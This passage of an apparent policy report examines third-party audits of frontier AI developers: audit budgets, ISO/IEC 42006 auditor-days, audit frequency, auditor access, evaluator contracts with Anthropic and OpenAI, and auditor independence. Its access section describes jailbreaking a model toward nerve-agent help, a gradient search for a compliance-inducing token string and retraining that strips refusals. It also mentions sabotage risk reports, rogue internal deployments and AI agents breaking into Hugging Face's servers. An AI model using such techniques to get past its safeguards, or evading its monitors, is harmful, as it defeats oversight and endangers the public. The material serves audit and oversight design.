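The best budget is therefore about $5.1 million. If the harm were $2 billion, 2^e would have to double, which adds only $1 million to the budget. A tenfold error in the estimated harm or in the probability of a flaw would change the budget by only about $3.3 million.

The best budget depends more on how well auditing works. If halving the chance of missing the flaw cost $3 million, the best budget would rise to about $10.6 million. If it cost more than about $35 million, the cheapest choice would be not to audit. That would be a reason to develop better audit methods or not build the system, rather than to ignore the flaw.

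Who bears the loss also matters. A developer that expected to pay only a tenth of the $1 billion, with the public bearing the rest, would minimise its own costs by spending about $1.8 million on auditing. This is one reason for a law to require more auditing than companies would buy voluntarily.

More hours of the same work may also stop helping. Suppose that 20 per cent of serious flaws cannot be detected without access to the model's inner workings. An expected loss of $10 million would remain however much the developer spent on ordinary tests. If deeper access cost an extra $2 million and reduced the undetected share to 5 per cent, it would remove $7.5 million of that loss. In such cases an auditor should move to a higher assurance level instead of working longer at the lower one.

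Nobody knows any of the three inputs for a real AI system. There is no long record of similar models from which to calculate how often serious flaws occur. The possible damage ranges from an embarrassing news story to a catastrophe, and depends on how people use the system. Experiments with planted faults give only a rough idea of how often auditors miss real ones. The $5.1 million figure is therefore not evidence that a real developer should buy an AAL-3 audit, even though such an audit costs about that much. The model is more useful for showing which missing information matters most, which in this case is how much each extra dollar of auditing improves detection.

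### Rules that set the effort instead

Since nobody can do this calculation reliably, lawmakers and standards bodies use quantities that are easier to measure. Illinois uses computing power and revenue to decide which developers need an audit. Both figures are hard to dispute, but they determine only whether an audit happens, so a developer just above the revenue threshold has the same yearly duty as one with a hundred times the revenue. New York's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act also require yearly audits, a schedule that suits budgets and annual reports but isn't tied to how fast an algorithm changes.

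Certifiers have a more detailed rule. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out how certifiers should audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. The annex on audit time in ISO/IEC 42006 is binding. According to the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), the certifier counts the people involved in the life cycle of the client's AI systems, works out a number of auditor-days (one auditor working for one day) and then adjusts that number for other factors.

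Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by an audit firm, gives starting figures for the number of auditor-days. It distinguishes companies that produce AI systems from those that only use them, and allows more time for companies with several roles. Contractors and part-time staff count according to the hours they work. The last column of the table below divides a producer's auditor-days by the largest headcount in the band.

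| People involved in AI | Producer (days) | User (days) | Several roles (days) | Producer, days per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 | 0.19 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 0.10 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 | 0.07 |

NABCB, the Indian accreditation board that checks certifiers, reproduces many of the standard's clauses in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier may divide the calculated time among its team but may not reduce the total, and must add time if it needs to evaluate how the client corrected a failure. These rules protect careful certifiers from competitors offering a cheaper two-day audit.

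The clauses leave some doubt about which days count. The general rules for certifiers exclude time spent by technical experts who are not auditors, but the audit times in ISO/IEC 42006 relate to the audit team and any technical experts on site. Two certifiers might therefore disagree about whether to count a machine-learning specialist's day.

Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many procedures and documents an auditor must read, but it's a poor measure of how dangerous a company's products are. A company of ten people might make an agent that can move money at hundreds of banks, while a company of 150 makes a program that improves holiday photographs. The starting figures for audit time are 5 days for the small company and 13 days for the large one. Certifiers must consider the risks of a client's products when they set the audit time, which may narrow this gap.

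These audits are also much shallower than an examination of a frontier developer. At an assumed rate of $2,000 a day, 13 days would cost $26,000, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for AAL-1. The difference is partly justified because the certifier does not have to find out what a model can do.

### Is the amount of auditing just a convention?

In *The Audit Society* (1999), the accounting scholar Michael Power offers an explanation for rules like these. He studied the spread of auditing through public life and argued that people demand more from audits than audits can deliver. One difficulty is that nobody can directly observe how much assurance an audit has produced. If a company passes its audit and no scandal follows, the auditor may have done excellent work, there may have been nothing to find, or a flaw may have gone unnoticed. Auditors therefore find it hard to prove that they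 did enough, so they defend how much they did by pointing to what their profession normally does.

A table of auditor-days fits this description well. A certifier can show that it spent the 13 days that the standard requires on a client, but cannot show that 13 days catch twice as many problems as 6. Power also warned that audits impose their own values on organisations, with harmful side effects. A safety team that knows auditors will count its completed risk reviews may write many short ones and have less time for the one model it is worried about.

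Other scholars have challenged the thesis. Humphrey and Owen (2000) reviewed it critically but constructively in *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*. Maltby acknowledged its extraordinary success in *There is no such thing as audit society*, but was far less willing to accept it. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) argued that auditing need not undermine an organisation's values and may even strengthen them.

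AI auditors can also answer Power's argument in a way that most other auditors can't, because experiments with planted faults measure part of an audit's output. If auditors with 6 days found as many planted faults as auditors with 13, the extra week would be hard to justify. This works much better for models than for companies, because researchers can copy a model and plant faults in some of the copies, which they can't do with a company. Power's argument is therefore strongest for governance audits, where the amount of work will continue to depend heavily on convention.

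A convention can still be useful because it lets a regulator see who has done less than the minimum. But people may start to treat meeting the minimum as proof that the audit was thorough.

### Matching repetition to the rate of change

An audit's conclusion describes a company or system at one point in time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate, based on 2024 data, that frontier developers release major models about every 110 days. If a developer kept to this pace and was audited once a year, it would replace the audited model within four months, and its customers would have to rely on an outdated conclusion for the other eight.

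Brundage and colleagues suggest that how often auditors examine each part of a company should depend on how quickly it changes. Governance, safety culture and security practices change slowly, so auditors could study them in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review of whether the company followed its own rules. Software would monitor live systems, whose settings and users may change daily, and alert the auditors when a system moved outside the limits they had approved.

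Another simple model explains why these intervals should differ. Suppose that each audit costs c and finds every fault, that new faults arise r times a year, and that each does harm at a rate of h a year until an audit finds it. With T years between audits, a fault lasts T/2 years on average. Audits then cost c/T a year, and faults cost r × h × T/2. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / (r × h)).

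With invented figures of $1 million per audit, one new fault every two years and harm of $16 million a year per fault, the best interval between audits is √(2/8) = 0.5 years. Audits and harm together would cost $4 million a year with an audit every six months, $5 million with one every year and more than $12 million with one every month. If an automated check could find the same faults for $10,000, the best interval would fall to about 18 days. If faults arose 100 times as often, the interval would be a tenth as long. Frequent automated checks therefore suit live systems, but many governance problems require an expensive human investigation, which is worth repeating only occasionally.

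Certifiers of AI management systems already combine scheduled audits with some reviews triggered by events. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the clauses that NABCB reproduces require a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year except the year of renewal. Certifiers can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint or respond to a change. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's guide for its clients, says surveillance visits normally take place every six months. If LRQA finds a major failure on one of these visits, it normally returns within three months.

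At each surveillance visit, LRQA also agrees the themes of the next one with the client. This helps the client have the right staff and records ready, but the client then knows which areas will get less attention.

Event-triggered reviews depend on the auditor learning about the event. LRQA asks clients to submit a formal request when the scope of their certificate changes significantly, for example when headcount changes. For a frontier developer, headcount matters less than a new model or a looser filter. A company that chooses which changes to report may be slow to report an embarrassing one. At AAL-2, auditors would confirm that the deployed model was the one they had examined, so a company could not easily replace it without telling them.

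### Conclusions that expire

Between audits, readers may rely on a conclusion that is no longer true, even if the schedule is well designed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, European aviation rules require an organisation to apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

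Ordinary certificates for AI management do not expire as easily. Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, a certifier must suspend a certificate if, for example, the client persistently or seriously breaks the requirements or refuses an audit that is due. The examples do not include a new model. This is defensible because the certificate concerns how the company is managed, but a customer could easily assume that it also covers the model released last week.

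The hardest part is deciding which changes are material. Suppose a developer adjusts its chatbot 20 times a week, and one adjustment in 100 affects safety. Reviewing every adjustment would mean about 100 reviews for each one that mattered. Reviewing only large adjustments would take less work, but small ones add up. If a filter blocked 95 per cent of dangerous answers during the audit, and only a drop of 2 percentage points triggered a review, the developer could lower the figure to 90 per cent in five 1-point steps without triggering a review. Auditors can prevent this by comparing each new setting with the one they audited, rather than with the previous one.

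Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no accepted threshold for a material change, and they warn auditors against overreacting. A rule that cancelled a certificate after any update could make a product less safe, because a developer might delay fixing a security hole to keep its certificate. Flagging the certificate while the auditor reviews the change avoids much of this problem, provided that urgent repairs can go ahead in the meantime.

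### Who can afford all this?

Gomez and colleagues point out that frequent audits burden development and safety teams. If three auditors each ask the same safety researcher for the same records every quarter, that researcher has less time to make the model safer. Companies could reduce this burden by keeping one set of evidence for several auditors. Certifiers may already combine an AI audit with an information security audit, as long as the AI findings remain easy to identify. They may also take another certifier's earlier work into account if they obtain enough evidence of that certifier's findings.

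Audits burden smaller firms more because much of the cost is fixed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost a company with $5 million in annual revenue 6 to 12 per cent of that revenue, but a company with $500 million only about 0.1 per cent. In Sensiba's guide, a ten-person producer likewise needs about seven times as many auditor-days per person as one with 175 people. Large developers might therefore welcome a demanding rule that keeps competitors out.

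To limit costs for small companies, the depth of an audit should depend on what the system can do and what it has access to. Exempting every small company would also solve the cost problem, but it could leave a dangerous model without an audit. A start-up that adapts another company's model to summarise meetings may need only a few auditor-days, and a new check when it adds a powerful tool. One that trains one of the world's most capable models needs at least AAL-1, and if it cannot afford that, an investor, insurer or government could help pay.

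## What access, confidentiality and publication terms do auditors work under?

The developer decides what an auditor may see, whom they may question and what they may publish. For frontier AI, the two sides set these terms in private contracts. Since October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators have published the main terms of several of these contracts.

### What each kind of access reveals

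In 2024 most outside testers could only send a model requests and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors needed more access. They compared several kinds, which the table illustrates with invented findings about a chatbot.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
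| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's requests | An oddly worded request gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | The model refuses every time but comes close to answering |
| White-box | The weights and everything computed from them, and the ability to retrain the model | A few hours of retraining removes the refusals |
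| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | The company saw the problem in its own tests and released the model anyway |

White-box access lets auditors do some searches with far fewer trials. Suppose an auditor wants to find a 20-token string that makes a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary comply with a dangerous request. There are 20 × 50,000 = 1 million ways to change one token in the string. An auditor with black-box access would have to try these changes one by one. An auditor with the weights can use one gradient calculation to roughly estimate the effect of each change, then try only the few hundred most promising.

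Casper and colleagues expected developers to worry about leaks. They suggested that auditors could run white-box methods through an interface without receiving the weights, or work on the developer's premises.

Developers have since expanded auditors' access to their companies more than to their models' inner workings. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR unredacted copies of a report on the risk of its models committing sabotage and of an internal team's draft review of that report. For the study of rogue deployments in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR the raw "chains of thought" of their most capable internal models. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and companies often summarise it or hide it from customers. In October six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, where they use the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic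 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Apollo Research points out that evaluators inside a company can check, for example, whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. But access to a company doesn't replace access to its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR based an assessment that ended in October on Anthropic's records and interviews with Anthropic's researchers, and neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's own measurements of those models.

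### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic describes METR's access as "employee-like" and compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each organisation works within an agreed scope, and that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the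 choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people in Anthropic's offices | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like access to internal tools | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought; selected internal tests; past transcripts; safety case documents |
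| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended heavily on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

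METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose the run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, which is the closest of the four projects to what Casper and colleagues wanted. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

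Transluce's contract has the clearest gap between what an evaluator can learn and what the public can. If Transluce discovered that OpenAI's tests miss deception in a model that only employees use, it could not publish the finding, but it could include it in the unredacted report that goes to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and has authority over the company. Customers and regulators would have to trust it to act on the finding.

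OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness the company has not yet repaired. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. AI audit contracts could set a similar limit, so that repeated requests for delay could not keep a finding unpublished until the model was obsolete.

### When readers cannot see the evidence

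A company's right to redact can keep readers from seeing much of the evidence behind an audit's conclusions. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had up to October 2025. But the report opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they hid, though it did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

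The terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas its October announcement described only narrow redactions. METR's access began on 12 August, two months before that announcement, so later reports may have different terms.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. This argument is stronger than it is for most trade secrets, because people who worry about the pace of AI development would not want every laboratory to learn how to speed it up. But Anthropic also profits from keeping this information from competitors, and it decided for itself which details were too dangerous to publish. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had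 to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The access was still useful. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic conceded that the true speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of 2, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report alone would have had little reason to suspect.

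METR has also been free to publish criticism. METR (2026) wrote in May that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

Readers of a company's accounts never see the accountant's working papers, but they accept this because the accountant followed published standards and a regulator can inspect the papers afterwards. Frontier AI has neither safeguard yet, so readers have less reason to trust an audit whose evidence is secret. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes the science of losing control of AI as nascent, with no settled methods of measurement, and argues that nobody can develop safety standards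 while relying on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. AI evaluators should therefore publish more of their evidence than accountants do, at least until such standards exist.

Auditors can partly make up for a redaction by disclosing that it mattered. In its study of four companies, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report said so. It had made the opposite statement in November, so readers can tell which report they can check and which they have to take on trust. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage, including how much Anthropic removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.

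### What may employees tell an evaluator?

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for and which official statements to doubt. They also know trade secrets, and people can disagree about how much employees may say, as happened at OpenAI.

OpenAI confirmed on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the three had done.

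The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

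Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the policies or the messages. Both accounts could be largely true, since someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share something that a confidentiality policy forbids. A written list of what staff may tell METR, and whom to ask when unsure, would have made a violation easier to avoid and to prove. Without one, cautious employees will say less than the company would permit, and the evaluator will not know what it missed.

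OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, announced five weeks later, are more explicit. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may publish material based on what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation" or Apollo can establish it independently.

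OpenAI has a legitimate reason to check its employees' statements, because an employee may be mistaken or have outdated information. But the rule could bias what Apollo publishes. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten things, five reassuring and five worrying, and OpenAI confirms all the reassuring ones but only two of the worrying ones. If Apollo could not establish the other three itself, readers would see five points in OpenAI's favour and two against. However, Apollo has the right to say when OpenAI declines an attestation and how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that three statements were missing.

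Requiring approval in advance is harder to defend when an employee believes a manager is hiding a problem, because Apollo would have to alert the company before hearing the details. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients.

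Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Secrets, security and privacy

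Anthropic argues against publishing everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Sharing this information with an evaluator instead gives thieves another place to steal it from.

That risk is real, as two security incidents at METR this year show (METR, 2026). In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Frontier developers have also had secrets stolen.

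Evaluators can reduce the danger by limiting who knows what. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Secrets are also harder to copy when evaluators work on the developer's premises and devices, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to arrange.

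On-site work also makes it harder for auditors to keep their test questions from the developer. The contract should therefore restrict what the developer may record about the auditor's work, as well as what the auditor may take away.

Privacy law is a separate obstacle because a developer cannot waive its customers' rights. Suppose an auditor wants to read 10,000 random conversations to see how often a chatbot encourages self-harm. Some users will have mentioned their illnesses, employers or children. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company needs a legal basis for sharing such data and must share no more than necessary. It could remove names and let auditors read the text on site and take away only totals. But other details may still identify people, and removing all personal details would make the data useless for checking whether the chatbot leaks them. Auditors who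 need real conversations should agree on these steps with the developer before the audit starts, because legal review may otherwise take longer than the audit itself.

### Time and computing power

Testers used to get access shortly before a release, if at all. In 2025 METR said that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 compared with an earlier model, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates, but early access helps less if testers have little time to use it.

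The newer arrangements allow more time. METR's access for its assessment of Anthropic's research lasted about 11 weeks, and Apollo's project at OpenAI will last four months. Neither period is tied to the release of one model, so the evaluators can follow up surprising results. But the findings may still arrive after the company has made the decision they concern. If employees start using a model in the first month, for example, a warning in the fourth may come too late to prevent an accident inside the company.

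Running the tests also costs money. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs, which a nonprofit might otherwise struggle to afford. But whoever sets the budget influences the result, because models often do better with more tokens. One attempt at each of the UK AI Security Institute's 71 hacking exercises, at 50 million tokens per attempt, would use about 3.6 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $36,000, and ten attempts at each would cost about $360,000. A developer could severely limit an audit without refusing access to anything, by granting a tenth of the computing power the auditor had planned to use.

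### How should an auditor report a refusal?

Accountants have a fixed procedure for clients who withhold evidence. Under the IAASB's ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, an auditor who meets such a refusal after starting work first asks the managers to reconsider. If they will not, the auditor tells the board and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If that fails, the next step depends on how much the missing evidence could matter:

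- If the possible effects are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part.
- If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit or, where that is impossible, issues a disclaimer, which states that the auditor gives no opinion.

Suppose a developer makes ten promises in its safety framework but refuses to show its auditor the logs of who has copied the model weights. The auditor could report that the developer kept the other nine promises, but that they could not check the one on protecting the weights. If the developer refused to share any records about its internal models, and seven of the ten promises concerned those models, the auditor should give no overall opinion.

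The AI evaluator Transluce will publish what it requested from OpenAI, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo, another evaluator, will list the questions it could not assess. Readers will still have to work out whether a refusal undermines one finding or the whole report. ISA 705 requires financial auditors to decide this themselves, and AI evaluators could make the same distinction without adopting the rest of the standard.

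The procedure has a loophole when the scope is negotiable. If a contract leaves out Slack, the company has not refused access to it, so the auditor could issue an unqualified report without having seen any Slack messages. Auditors should also disclose what they requested during the negotiations but did not get.

Redaction affects readers more than auditors. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic removed from its November report, so it had no reason to qualify its conclusion because of the redactions. An auditor who could not see the evidence would have to add that qualification.

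### Could evaluators agree on minimum terms?

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September, it wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare contracts without piecing together announcements and press reports. However, documenting poor conditions does not improve them, and an evaluator that insists on better ones may lose the work to a less demanding competitor.

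Evaluators would be in a stronger position if they all asked for terms that a leading developer has already accepted. Taken together, the current contracts provide several:

- The developer cannot block or redact a finding because it is unfavourable (Apollo Research at OpenAI).
- The evaluator may say whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence (METR at Anthropic).
- The evaluator may publish a list of the requests that the developer refused (Transluce at OpenAI).
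- A board committee receives the full, unredacted findings (Transluce at OpenAI).
- The evaluator sets its own priorities within the agreed area (METR at OpenAI).

A developer would find it hard to call any of these terms unworkable, since it or a close competitor has agreed to them. But none of them gives evaluators a secure right to return for another assessment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second assessment. A contract that guaranteed the second assessment whatever the first one found would remove any pressure to soften the first report.

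Neither company has given an outsider the final say over redactions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but both belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. An arbitrator with a security clearance could instead read the original and redacted versions of a disputed passage and decide whether the information was sensitive enough to redact, though the developer would have to trust one more person with it.

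## Who is able to carry out the audits, and who checks the auditors?

Good access helps only if the auditor knows what to look for and has no incentive to overlook problems. Few organisations can yet offer both expertise and independence in auditing frontier AI, and governments have only begun to decide which auditors to trust.

### Two kinds of expertise

Illinois's law requires annual audits from 2028 but sets few requirements for who may do them. Auditors must show competence, including experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, and must not share a financial interest with the developer. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that the law creates no licence, register or disciplinary board. James and Chase Malackowski, who wrote the column, run an AI assurance company and would gain from the new profession they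 call for.

They describe two groups of candidates. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against written controls, but have not yet combined that skill with knowledge of frontier models. AI evaluation laboratories know and test the models, but do not usually give opinions on whether a company complied with its rules. Suppose a developer says that its testers failed to get its model to help with a nerve agent. An accountant would check that the records were complete and that the right manager approved them, but might not notice that the testers used weak methods. An evaluator would notice that, but might not look for an earlier test that the company had left out of its records. Desai likewise argues that both kinds of knowledge are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

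The column adds that many laboratories have research relationships with the developers, and that the Illinois law forbids such relationships. The second claim is too broad, because the law forbids a shared financial interest, and an unpaid collaboration may not count as one.

Nobody can say how many qualified auditors exist, since there is no agreed qualification. The published contracts suggest there are few, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord wanted a year-round team the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic, they would need 36 specialists. This is a small number, but the specialists must understand frontier models and not work for a developer, and developers compete to hire the same people. Laws that covered thousands of ordinary AI systems would require many more auditors, though with more common skills.

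Faveri, Auld and Renckens had already warned in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (2024) that demand for AI audits far exceeded the supply of people able to do them, which could make audits slower and more expensive. They also expected the organisations that train and certify auditors to compete by making their courses cheaper and quicker. Joint teams are a faster remedy than training more auditors. An accounting firm could lead an audit and hire an evaluator for the technical work, but the accountants would still be responsible for the audit opinion, so they would need to know enough to challenge the evaluator.

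### How a lenient auditor wins repeat work

In most AI audits, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer, hopes to keep the work for five more years, and finds a serious problem. If the auditor reports it, there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer will hire somebody else, so reporting the problem costs the auditor 0.6 × $5 million = $3 million on average. If the auditor keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that the problem will come to light and cost the auditor $20 million in damages and lost business, or $1 million on average. The auditor therefore loses $2 million less on average by keeping quiet.

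In this example, any one of three changes would remove the advantage:

- Inspections could raise the chance of exposure to 15 per cent.
- Courts or regulators could raise the penalty to $60 million.
- A rule that made auditors harder to replace could cut the chance of losing the client to 20 per cent.

Higher penalties work less well on small auditors, because an organisation with $2 million in the bank cannot pay $60 million.

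Audits can become less strict even if no auditor is dishonest. Developers keep the auditors who happen to interpret ambiguous evidence generously and replace the others, so after a few years the generous ones have most of the work. AI audits are especially vulnerable to this because many of their criteria are vague. X replaced FTI, which had criticised its risk assessments. This fits the pattern, although X may have had other reasons.

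The best evidence on how to change this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

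The researchers made these changes at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. A measurement at a chimney is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a safety team felt free to object to a release. But the conflict of interest is the same, and the experiment shows that different rules can change auditors' behaviour quickly.

### Enron and the regulator that followed

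Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and one noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client and, after Enron complained, removed a partner who had objected to Enron's accounting. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits by more than $500 million, and it went bankrupt a month later. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about the audit. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

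Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be careful. That reason was not enough for Andersen itself, because the partners who handled the Enron account gained directly from keeping the client, while the whole firm shared the risk.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects audits, and can fine or ban firms. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Levies on listed companies and brokers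 fund the PCAOB, but each company still pays its own auditor.

Inspections seem to have improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors who faced inspection with others who did not. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* reports that auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

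Inspections have not made poor audits rare. The PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so ordinary audits are probably better than this. Inspectors have also had conflicts of interest. Former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired, and current staff who wanted jobs there, gave the firm confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Technical staff at any regulator of AI auditors would face the same temptation, because they could earn far more at the firms they inspect.

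### Who else could pay?

Each alternative to the present system solves one problem and creates another:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pay into a shared fund, and an independent body hires the auditors | No auditor depends on one client's fees | Companies may lobby over the size of the fund and who gets the work |
| A regulator assigns an auditor, and the developer pays | The developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor | The auditor may lack the right skills, and good work does not win more clients |
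| An insurer hires the auditor | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a problem | The insurer has little reason to care about harm its policy does not cover |
| Donors fund the auditor | The auditor needs no fee from the developer | Donors may lose interest, and the auditor still needs the developer's permission to get in |
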